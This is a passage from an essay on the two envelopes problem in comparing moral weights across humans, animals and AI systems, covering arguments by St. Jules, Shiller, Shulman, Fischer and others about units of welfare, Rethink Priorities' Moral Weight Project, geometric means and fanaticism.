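| Human value | Probability | Possible alien values | Average gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
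| 1 | ¼ | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | ½ | 1 or 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | ¼ | 2 | −2 |

If she always switches, her expected gain is ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 − ¼ × 2 = 0. The average ratio of alien to human value is 1.25, but that doesn't justify always switching. She should switch if she finds 1 or 2 and stay if she finds 4, which gains her 0.5 on average. As Ackermans explains for envelopes, rarer but larger losses from switching at high amounts offset the many small gains at low ones.

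Shiller describes two ways to make the alien look better after every possible discovery. One is to give aliens higher possible values from the start, but then the amnesiac should favour them before she has any experiences, and she wouldn't accept the first penny. The other is to spread the prior over infinitely many values so that each has a probability of zero. Learning something with zero prior probability is known to cause predictable losses for other reasons.

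Strictly, there is a third way, because the alien only has to be worth more *on average* after each discovery. Ackermans gives a suitable prior for envelopes. Someone tosses a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, they put $2ⁿ in one envelope and double that in the other. If you open one at random and find more than the $2 minimum, the other has a 40% chance of holding double and a 60% chance of holding half, so it is worth 1.1 times as much on average. If you find $2, the other must hold $4. So you would want to switch whatever amount you found. But the expected amount in each envelope is infinite, so any amount you find is less than expected. Ackermans thinks such a prior is probably irrational in realistic situations, and that wanting to switch after looking is no reason to switch before.

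Finnveden accepts that a prior solves the problem, but objects that nobody uses one. If people did, he would expect writers to ask their readers how good or bad they thought conscious experience could be, and then have them compare that with their own lives. About half of well-calibrated readers should find their experience more intense than expected, which would be strong evidence that humans matter more relative to animals. He has never seen anyone try this, and he thinks that is because it makes no sense. Like Tomasik, he takes the comparison to be a question of values, with no common units in which to define a prior.

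Shiller's reply shows that human units need not lead to predictable losses, but it doesn't show that anyone is using them correctly. In the table, an alien is worth 2 humans if human experience is worth 1, 1.25 humans if it is worth 2, and half a human if it is worth 4. The human value can stay constant in each row, as St. Jules wants, but the right ratio depends on which row is true. People who estimate a chicken's moral weight usually start from neurons and behaviour, and they don't consider how intense human pain is when choosing the probabilities. St. Jules could say that those probabilities are what we believe now and already take our experience into account, but someone would have to carry out Finnveden's exercise to show that they do.

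### Theories that predict only ratios

Another commenter on St. Jules's post used to agree with him but came to think that experiencing human welfare can't settle how to compare theories. The commenter imagines a robot without feelings that works out the correct theory of welfare by interviewing people. It learns that breaking an arm is ten times as bad as stubbing a toe, but not how bad either is in absolute terms. The robot wouldn't be surprised if God told it that a stubbed toe was worth −1 "hedon", or a thousandth of that. Even if God let it feel the pain for a moment, it would have had no reason to expect one amount rather than another.

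The commenter thinks every theory of welfare is in the robot's position, because it predicts ratios and not amounts. You therefore can't use how much pain you feel to work out whether human welfare would be the same under two theories. If you already had reason to think that humans have five times as much welfare under one theory as under another, you should still think so after stubbing your toe.

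To compare chickens with humans, you would then need three things for each theory i: its probability pᵢ, the chicken's value relative to a human's, Cᵢ/Hᵢ, and the amount of human welfare Hᵢ. The result is

E[C]/E[H] = Σ pᵢHᵢ(Cᵢ/Hᵢ) / Σ pᵢHᵢ.

Only the relative sizes of the Hᵢ matter. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and a chicken is worth nothing under the first and 0.01 of a human under the second. If human welfare is the same under both, the chicken's expected weight is 0.005 of a human's. If human welfare is 100 times greater under the first, the weight is 0.01/101, or about 0.0001. If human welfare is 100 times greater under the second, the weight is almost 0.01.

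In an example much like Karnofsky's, the commenter agrees that human welfare should be equal under both theories, since they differ about chickens and there is no particular reason to think they differ about humans. Once this assumption is explicit, calculating in chicken units gives the same answer as calculating in human units. The commenter disagrees with St. Jules about other pairs of theories. For example, two theories might agree on how many neurons a brain needs to be sentient, but under one, welfare rises in proportion to the number of neurons, and under the other, in proportion to its square. The commenter thinks it reasonable to expect much more human welfare under the second.

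In an invented example, a chicken has 10 times the minimum number of neurons and a human has 1,000 times the minimum. The chicken is worth 0.01 of a human under the first theory and 0.0001 under the second. If human welfare is the same under both theories, the chicken's expected weight is about 0.005 of the human's. If the welfare of a creature with the minimum number of neurons is the same instead, the chicken is worth 10 or 100 such creatures and the human 1,000 or 1,000,000, so the chicken's expected weight is about 0.0001 of the human's.

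St. Jules replies that we aren't in the robot's position, because we understand all value in relation to our own experiences. He would hold human welfare constant across both neuron theories, at least if both are versions of hedonism. He extends his water analogy to gravity, asking whether the commenter would also deny that Newton's and Einstein's theories share a common scale, since both were meant to explain the same observations. He concedes that experience doesn't determine a unique scale, so there may be several common scales that disagree.

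Shiller distinguishes what is the case from what would have been. If suffering doesn't rise in proportion to brain size, perhaps our lives would have been worse if it did. But an average over theories concerns what is actually the case, and if suffering does rise in that way, that is true of the pain we already have. For the two neuron theories, this seems to me a good reason to hold the human constant, because people have felt human pain and nobody knows what it is like to be a creature at the minimum.

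However, this reply is hard to combine with the Bayesian answer to Finnveden. That answer needs a prior over absolute amounts of welfare, so that the amnesiac can learn from feeling human pain which row of the table she is in. If human experience defines the scale, there is no absolute amount for her to discover. St. Jules then has to rely on his other point, that nobody starts out without experiences.

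### How well people know their own experience

Cotton-Barratt also doubts that human experience is familiar enough to serve as the unit. People may well differ in how intensely they feel things. Suppose you think a stranger's pain is equally likely to be twice or half as intense as yours. In units of your pain, the stranger's is worth 1.25 on average, so you should put the stranger first. The stranger should put you first for the same reason, and a society of altruists who all reasoned this way would make systematic mistakes.

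Memory causes a similar problem. More is at stake if people remember past pain as milder than it was than if they remember it as worse, so taking expected values means acting as though the pain was worse than they remember. People also deceive themselves, for instance by insisting they are fine while they suffer. If there is some chance that most of a person's morally relevant experience is hidden from her, her expected moral weight is higher than the experience she knows about would suggest.

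Cotton-Barratt offers these conclusions, which he doesn't accept, as cases where simply taking expected values goes wrong in the same way it does for aliens. St. Jules agrees with nearly all of this, but he still thinks it is defensible to measure welfare against the experiences we have access to, provided we use several reference points.

That deals with memory better than with differences between people. Nobody thinks two strangers should each put the other first, and the obvious reason is that neither has evidence of being less sensitive than average. This reason appeals to a symmetrical prior, which overrides the calculation in units of one's own pain. St. Jules needs something like it to get from "my experience" to "human experience", but he then has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to titotal's aliens. He has a better answer for chickens, since their brains and behaviour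 give us evidence of a difference.

### Averaging so that the unit makes no difference

Vasco Grilo proposed to St. Jules and Shiller that they avoid the reversal by using a different kind of average. He gives a weight of 1/12 to the view that a human matters 389 times as much as a chicken, the ratio of their neuron counts, and 11/12 to the view that a human matters 3.01 times as much. The ordinary average in human units makes a chicken worth 0.305 of a human. The ordinary average in chicken units makes a human worth 35.2 chickens, so a chicken is worth 0.028 of a human.

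Grilo would use a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios together after raising each to the power of its weight:

389^(1/12) × 3.01^(11/12) ≈ 4.5.

A human is then worth about 4.5 chickens, and a chicken about 0.22 humans, regardless of which is used as the unit, because the geometric mean of reciprocals is the reciprocal of the geometric mean.

St. Jules objects that using the geometric mean is unprincipled because it doesn't maximise expected value. A ticket with an even chance of paying $1 or $100 has a geometric mean of $10, but anyone who regularly sold such tickets for $20 would lose a lot of money. The method also fails if a chicken might have no moral weight, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Grilo replies that no model should give a weight of exactly zero. Shiller allows that the geometric mean might be a better rule of thumb than the ordinary average,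 but thinks no method that uses only the ratios can be right.

Grilo says he endorses maximising expected value in principle. He defends the geometric mean on the grounds that it has combined forecasts better than the ordinary average on the prediction site Metaculus. But those forecasts were probability estimates, scored for accuracy. A decision about chickens also depends on how much is at stake if an unlikely view is true, and the geometric mean gives those stakes very little influence.

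Carl Shulman illustrates this by comparing the mass of one person with the mass of humanity. Suppose eleven of twelve measures are variations on mass per person, which give a ratio of 1, and the twelfth is total mass, which gives a ratio of about eight billion. With equal weights, the geometric mean is about 7, so humanity would have the mass of about seven people. Grilo answers that equal weights are appropriate only when we don't know which measure is best, and for mass we do know. That is a fair point about the weights, but if there really were a one-in-twelve chance that the ratio was eight billion, 7 would still be a poor guide to how much was at stake.

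St. Jules notes that the median also gives the same result in either unit, so this agreement is not a special advantage of the geometric mean. In Grilo's example, the median makes a chicken worth 0.33 of a human in both units, and would do so however large the neuron-based ratio was.

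## Use in Rethink Priorities' animal estimates and for AI systems

Rethink Priorities was already measuring animal welfare in human units before St. Jules, who had worked there, defended the practice. Its Moral Weight Project estimated welfare ranges for several farmed species. The researchers gathered evidence about each species' behaviour and nervous system and combined it with several models of how such evidence relates to the intensity of pleasure and pain. Every model sets the human welfare range at 1, so only the animals' figures vary between models. The median for chickens was 0.332.

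Bob Fischer, who worked on Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, has since called it badly named. Its figures estimate how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can be relative to a human's. They can be used as moral weights only under contentious assumptions, such as hedonism.

The 0.332 figure is a median, so it doesn't depend on the unit. But anyone who multiplies it by a number of chickens to compare grants is treating it as an expected value, and expected values do depend on the unit.

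### Elephants and fruit flies

In late 2023, Carl Shulman objected that the project's estimates greatly overstate the case for focusing on tiny animals. A reward or punishment may adjust millions of times as many computations in an elephant's brain as in a fruit fly's, and Shulman thinks moral weight might rise with that number.

To put figures on Shulman's example, suppose the elephant's number is a million times the fly's, and you give 1% probability to moral weight being proportional to that number and 99% to the two animals counting equally. With the fly as the unit, the elephant is worth about 10,000 flies. With the elephant as the unit, the fly is worth 0.99 of an elephant, and it is still worth 0.01 of one if you are 99% sure of proportionality. Flies are numerous enough to take priority even then. Shulman adds that the same reasoning would put thermostat-like programs or single neurons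 ahead of insects, and then electrons ahead of those. Since the project held the larger mind's value constant in the same way, he called its conclusions "predetermined and uninformative".

Shulman still favours more spending on animal welfare at the margin, because so few donors fund it. He also said that the effect is smaller for chickens than for shrimps or flies, and the figures for chickens and shrimps are consistent with this. The project's median for chickens is about 130 times what the ratio of neuron counts would give. For shrimps, Fischer's later book on the project gives 8% of the human figure, which is about 80,000 times the neuron ratio of about one in a million.

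Fischer replied that the team had considered the two envelopes problem at some length and still thought its approach worth developing. More neurons might make more intense pain possible, but they might also make an animal more intelligent, so that it needs less intense pain to guide it. Or there might be a low threshold of complexity beyond which extra neurons make no difference to feeling. Taking all these hypotheses into account, he expected elephants and flies to differ by perhaps a few orders of magnitude, but not five or six. He did not want the result to depend mainly on whichever unlikely hypothesis posits the largest difference.

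This reply doesn't settle which unit to use, because hypotheses that point in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose you give a 1% probability to the elephant counting a million times as much as the fly, 1% to the reverse, and 98% to equality. The elephant is then worth about 10,000 flies in fly units, and the fly is worth about 10,000 elephants in elephant units, so adding the opposite hypothesis makes the reversal worse.

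St. Jules argued against Shulman's hypothesis and gave it a probability below 0.1%. He argued that reinforcement happens unconsciously and could in principle be blocked without changing how an experience feels at the time. The amount of reinforcement probably also differs between physical pain, anxiety, grief and joy, so if it determined value, people would be systematically wrong about which of their own experiences matter most. These are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis, but in fly units even a 0.1% probability would make an elephant worth about 1,000 flies. Shulman also had other candidates, such as the number of possible connections in a brain, so the project still needed a reason for its choice of unit.

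### Three problems with ratios

Shiller supplied one in October 2024, after discussions with St. Jules, Fischer and other colleagues. He describes three ways an average like the project's could go wrong.

He calls the first the pinning problem. It arises when a name for an unknown amount, such as "what my envelope holds", refers to different amounts in different cases. Such an amount can still be the right unit of value. Suppose Trish picks one of two envelopes and Spencer cares only about how much he gets relative to her. He would rather have $2 when she has $1 than $500 when she has $1,000. Spencer should take the envelope Trish didn't pick, because the amount she gets is his unit of value.

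The ratio incorporation problem is that learning the ratio between two values doesn't determine which value to revise. In Shiller's example, an oracle says that a donation to a tuberculosis charity does either ten times as much good as one to a lead charity or half as much, and you find the two equally likely. If you hold the tuberculosis charity at 10, the lead charity is worth 1 or 20, which averages 10.5, so you should choose the lead charity. If you hold the lead charity at 10, the tuberculosis charity is worth 100 or 5, which averages 52.5, so you should choose the tuberculosis charity.

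The metric locality problem, which Tomasik raised, is that two theories may have no exchange rate, just as there is none between euros and degrees Fahrenheit. We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit only because we can match the two scales at two points.

The project matches its models at two points as well. Zero is the value of not existing as a being with welfare, and 1 is the human capacity for welfare. New evidence about the ratio between humans and chickens then changes only the chicken's figure. As in St. Jules's argument, the justification is that we know how our own pain feels whichever model is right. Shiller also has to assume that the evidence doesn't imply non-linear differences in value, which he admits is not a trivial assumption.

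The project's unit is less secure than the ones St. Jules proposes. People can learn how bad a pricked finger is by experiencing one, but the project sets the whole human welfare range, from the worst possible state to the best, at 1, and few people have been near either end. Shiller acknowledges that the project assumes we have direct access to this range and that such access is open to doubt.

Shiller also defends the project on the grounds that it assumes a single moral theory, hedonism. Its models treat brain size or avoidance behaviour as evidence of how much an animal feels, not as what makes the feeling matter. One set of models, based on the distinction between higher and lower pleasures, had an explicitly moral rationale, but Shiller says that removing it would barely change the results. He thinks that if there is no fact about what a shrimp feels beyond such evidence, that would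 undermine the project's aims, not its way of averaging.

If he is right that the uncertainty is empirical, Shulman's complaint is much weaker. A hypothesis on which flies feel almost nothing should lower their expected welfare only in proportion to its probability, just as a lottery ticket with a 99% chance of being worthless still has an expected value of 1% of the prize. But the estimates then depend heavily on the probabilities assigned to the models that give small animals high figures. Shiller defends the unit, but his argument does not support those probabilities.

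### Hedonism and other values

Many people think other things matter besides pleasure and pain. Shiller believes one can still average over two moral theories if something has value for the same reasons under both. For example, under a view he calls "hedonism+", pleasure and pain matter in the same way as under hedonism, but autonomy also matters. Pain can serve as the common unit, and the value of autonomy follows from how it trades off against pain under hedonism+.

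Nick Laing, a commenter on his post, had come across an example in which hedonism and a rival theory each have a probability of 50%, and hedonism seems to lose. Shiller reworked the figures so that pain matters as much under the rival theory as under hedonism, but human flourishing matters too.

| | Animal welfare | Global health |
|---|---|---|
| Laing's example: hedonism | 500 | 1 |
| Laing's example: rival theory | 1 | 1,000 |
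| Average | 250.5 | 500.5 |
| Shiller's version: hedonism | 500 | 1 |
| Shiller's version: hedonism and flourishing | 500 | 1,000 |
| Average | 500 | 500.5 |

Global health is twice as good as animal welfare in the first version and almost equal to it in the second. The first version assumes that a unit on one theory equals a unit on the other, while giving the animals' pain far less value on the rival theory. Once pain has the same value on both theories, the comparison depends on how much more flourishing is worth than freedom from suffering. Shiller wants anyone who relies on such an example to defend the ratio they choose. He doubts that other values vastly outweigh suffering on the views most people hold.

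This is close to St. Jules's use of reference points and has the same limit. Shiller isn't sure what to do when there is no value that both theories recognise for the same reasons.

In June 2025, Laing called for a new moral weights project, run by people who had not worked on the first. He complained that the original had largely disregarded neuron counts and that its way of scoring behaviour made tiny weights very unlikely. St. Jules thought a few people could instead use the data Rethink Priorities had already collected to work on the most likely points of disagreement. His suggestions included developing and defending measures based on neuron counts, and defending answers to the two envelopes problem that are less favourable to animals. He also wanted estimates under moral views other than hedonistic utilitarianism, and estimates of the probability that invertebrates can feel excruciating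 pain. Fischer welcomed outside work, called the original project a first pass and said a lack of funding had held up further research.

### Minds within a brain

Measuring welfare in human units doesn't always favour animals. A brain might contain conscious subsystems, parts with experiences of their own that the person cannot report. St. Jules says the unit should be the welfare a person can access and report, because our intuitions about the value of experience reflect only that. The welfare of any hidden subsystems would count in addition to this unit, so a whole human could be worth more than 1.

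The effect could be large. In an invented example, a human's reportable welfare is worth 1 and a chicken's is worth 0.3. There is also a 1% chance that brains contain subsystems worth 1 each, with 1,000 in a human brain and 1/389 as many in a chicken's, in line with its neuron count. The human's expected weight is then 11 and the chicken's about 0.33, so the chicken is worth 0.03 of a human instead of 0.3.

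Under more extreme ways of counting, two overlapping systems are separate minds even if they differ by a single neuron or electron. The number of minds might then grow exponentially with brain size, and one whale could have more moral weight than all living humans combined, which St. Jules finds absurd. He is fairly confident that his brain would still be conscious if it lost any one of its neurons, but he doesn't think he should count that slightly smaller system as an additional mind. He regards how to count minds as a moral question, so knowing how pain feels doesn't answer it.

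He also thinks that separate subsystems are unlikely in animals. Pleasure, pain and desire seem to depend on a late stage of processing, after the brain has integrated and interpreted what it senses. Evolution would tend to remove wasteful duplicates of these functions. Neither argument applies to artificial systems, where an engineer could build the same functions into many levels of one network.

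### Why artificial systems are harder to compare

St. Jules's post includes artificial systems among the beings to measure in human units. Shiller would not simply extend the Moral Weight Project's method to them, because the same behaviour is better evidence of a similar mind in animals that share our neuroanatomy and evolutionary history. He thinks play may be stronger evidence of this in chickens than in fruit flies, and an AI system shares even less with us than a fly does.

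Fischer was more pessimistic when someone asked him about estimating a welfare range for GPT-4. He agreed that the question was important but called it "basically intractable" for a hedonist at present, because we have no reason to think that any state of an AI system is of the same type as a state of an animal. If he is right, holding human pain constant provides a unit but won't help, because it might make no sense to express the AI's states in that unit.

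In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2024) nevertheless argue that researchers should try to compare the welfare of beings made of different materials. They point out that experts once thought comparisons between species were hopeless too. A rough comparison may be enough for some decisions, and AI systems, unlike ants, might one day give trustworthy reports of their experiences. Welfare may also be easier to observe under theories that base it on desires. This last idea fits St. Jules's use of separate reference points, since an AI system might be placed on a scale of preferences but not on a scale of pain.

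Fischer and Sebo illustrate a common scale with an elephant whose welfare runs from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant whose welfare runs from −0.009 to 0.009. If the elephant is 10% as badly off as it can be and the ant 50%, their welfare is −0.09 and −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off. They call the numbers at the ends of the scale arbitrary, which is true as long as there is only one estimate for each animal. But they also suggest estimating a being's welfare on each theory and then combining the results. Which animal comes out worse off can then depend on which being's welfare is held constant, a choice they don't discuss.

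Others use human units for AI without deriving them from St. Jules's argument. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts to forecast how soon digital minds' combined welfare capacity would match that of various numbers of humans. The median forecast was that it would match a billion humans' within five years of the first digital mind. The survey counted only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, which avoids the question of how to weigh large numbers of minds with less capacity. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that such a forecast requires some idea of what AI cognition would be like and of how large an individual is. The same hardware and software can serve many roles, so it is hard to tell where one individual ends and another begins.

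*Principles for AI Welfare Research* starts from the same idea as St. Jules, that our own mind is the only one we can access directly, but treats it as a reason the research will be difficult, whereas St. Jules uses it as a source of units for moral weight. Fischer would like to use Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Model, which takes a Bayesian approach to whether AI systems are conscious, as a blueprint for combining the animal data. Nobody working on AI welfare seems to have adopted St. Jules's proposal as a method or argued against it.

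### One mind the size of humanity

Shulman worries that the project's approach would give large AI minds too little weight. He imagines a single AI that directs billions of robot bodies and does about as much computation as all of humanity. He would not want to assign it only a millionth or a billionth of the welfare that the same robots would have with separate minds. He thinks even a half or a tenth might be a moral catastrophe, comparable to ignoring minds that aren't made of proteins. People could then raise measured welfare by assigning all the painful work to large integrated minds and the pleasant work to tiny ones.

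Owen Cotton-Barratt has nearly the opposite worry. In a comment on St. Jules's post, he wrote that using human units risks fanaticism, in which a very small probability of a very large value determines the decision. He was thinking of insects, single cells and neurons, but especially of artificial minds that might have a far greater capacity for experience than ours.

One example shows both dangers. Suppose there are a billion robots, each with as much computation as a human brain. If they have separate minds, they are worth a billion humans. Now suppose they share one mind, and you think there is a 99% chance that this mind counts as one human and a 1% chance that its welfare is proportional to its computation. Its expected weight is then about ten million humans. Shulman's complaint applies because this is only a hundredth of what the separate robots would be worth, and Cotton-Barratt's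 applies because a 1% chance makes one machine outweigh ten million people. If you measured weight in machines instead of humans, a human's expected weight would be 0.99.

With the human as the unit, the machine's weight can rise as far above 1 as the hypotheses allow, so the choice of unit isn't what makes Shulman's large mind count for too little. Shulman and St. Jules disagree about the hypotheses themselves. Shulman thinks that more neurons doing the same thing might make suffering more intense or more important. St. Jules sees no clear reason why they should, though he doesn't think that integration reduces value.

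### Fanaticism

St. Jules agrees with Cotton-Barratt that his own approach is very vulnerable to fanaticism if you maximise expected value, but he blames the maximising. The same problem arises without any uncertainty about units in Pascal's Mugging, where a stranger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet. Because you can't be certain that he is lying, the expected value of paying him is enormous.

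He proposes giving more weight to moral views that limit risky bets, and dividing resources among views without averaging over them. He imagines a series of budgets, ranging from one mainly for humans to one for all animals and another for almost everything that might conceivably have experiences, though he left artificial consciousness out of this sketch. He insists that caution apply to helping humans as well. If a 1% chance that chickens matter is too small to act on, so is a 1% chance that a project to help humans will succeed. Funding many independent projects of that kind reduces the overall risk, whereas grants to help chickens all fail if chickens don't matter, and the same is true of grants to help a giant AI.

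Averaging over moral theories can also lead to fanaticism. The commenter Linch asked Shiller whether a theory on which virtue matters 10,000 times as much as pleasure would outweigh hedonism even at a low probability. Shiller answered that theories on which there are more reasons should get more weight, and that anyone who dislikes the result should find another way to decide under moral uncertainty.

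Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, casts doubt on the usual ways of protecting such averages from fanaticism. Putting an upper limit on value helps only if every theory you take seriously has one, and total utilitarianism doesn't. Rescaling the theories with a statistical measure stops any of them from dominating, but it makes the decision insensitive to how much is at stake under each. These arguments count more against Shiller's averages over moral theories than against St. Jules, who would usually handle such disagreements with a moral parliament. The giant AI is still a problem for St. Jules, because its 1% could be an ordinary empirical probability within a single theory.

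He rightly replies that fanaticism doesn't originate in the choice of unit, but the unit does determine where it arises. On most hypotheses a chicken is worth between nothing and one human, so an unlikely hypothesis can't raise a single chicken's expected weight very far. An artificial mind's weight has no such limit, so someone who adopts human units for AI needs a rule for small probabilities much sooner than someone who uses them only for chickens.

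### An AI that makes the comparison

Fischer and Sebo expect that AI systems may have to compare the welfare of humans, animals and machines. St. Jules's argument gives an AI no reason to use human units unless it has human experiences. If it had experiences of its own, it could, like the aliens, use those as its unit, which would tend to raise the expected weight it gives to humans.

An AI with no experience of welfare would have no unit of welfare to hold constant. In his reply to Finnveden, St. Jules said he could imagine an AI in the amnesiac's position. He suggested that it use a moral parliament or some other method that needs no common unit.
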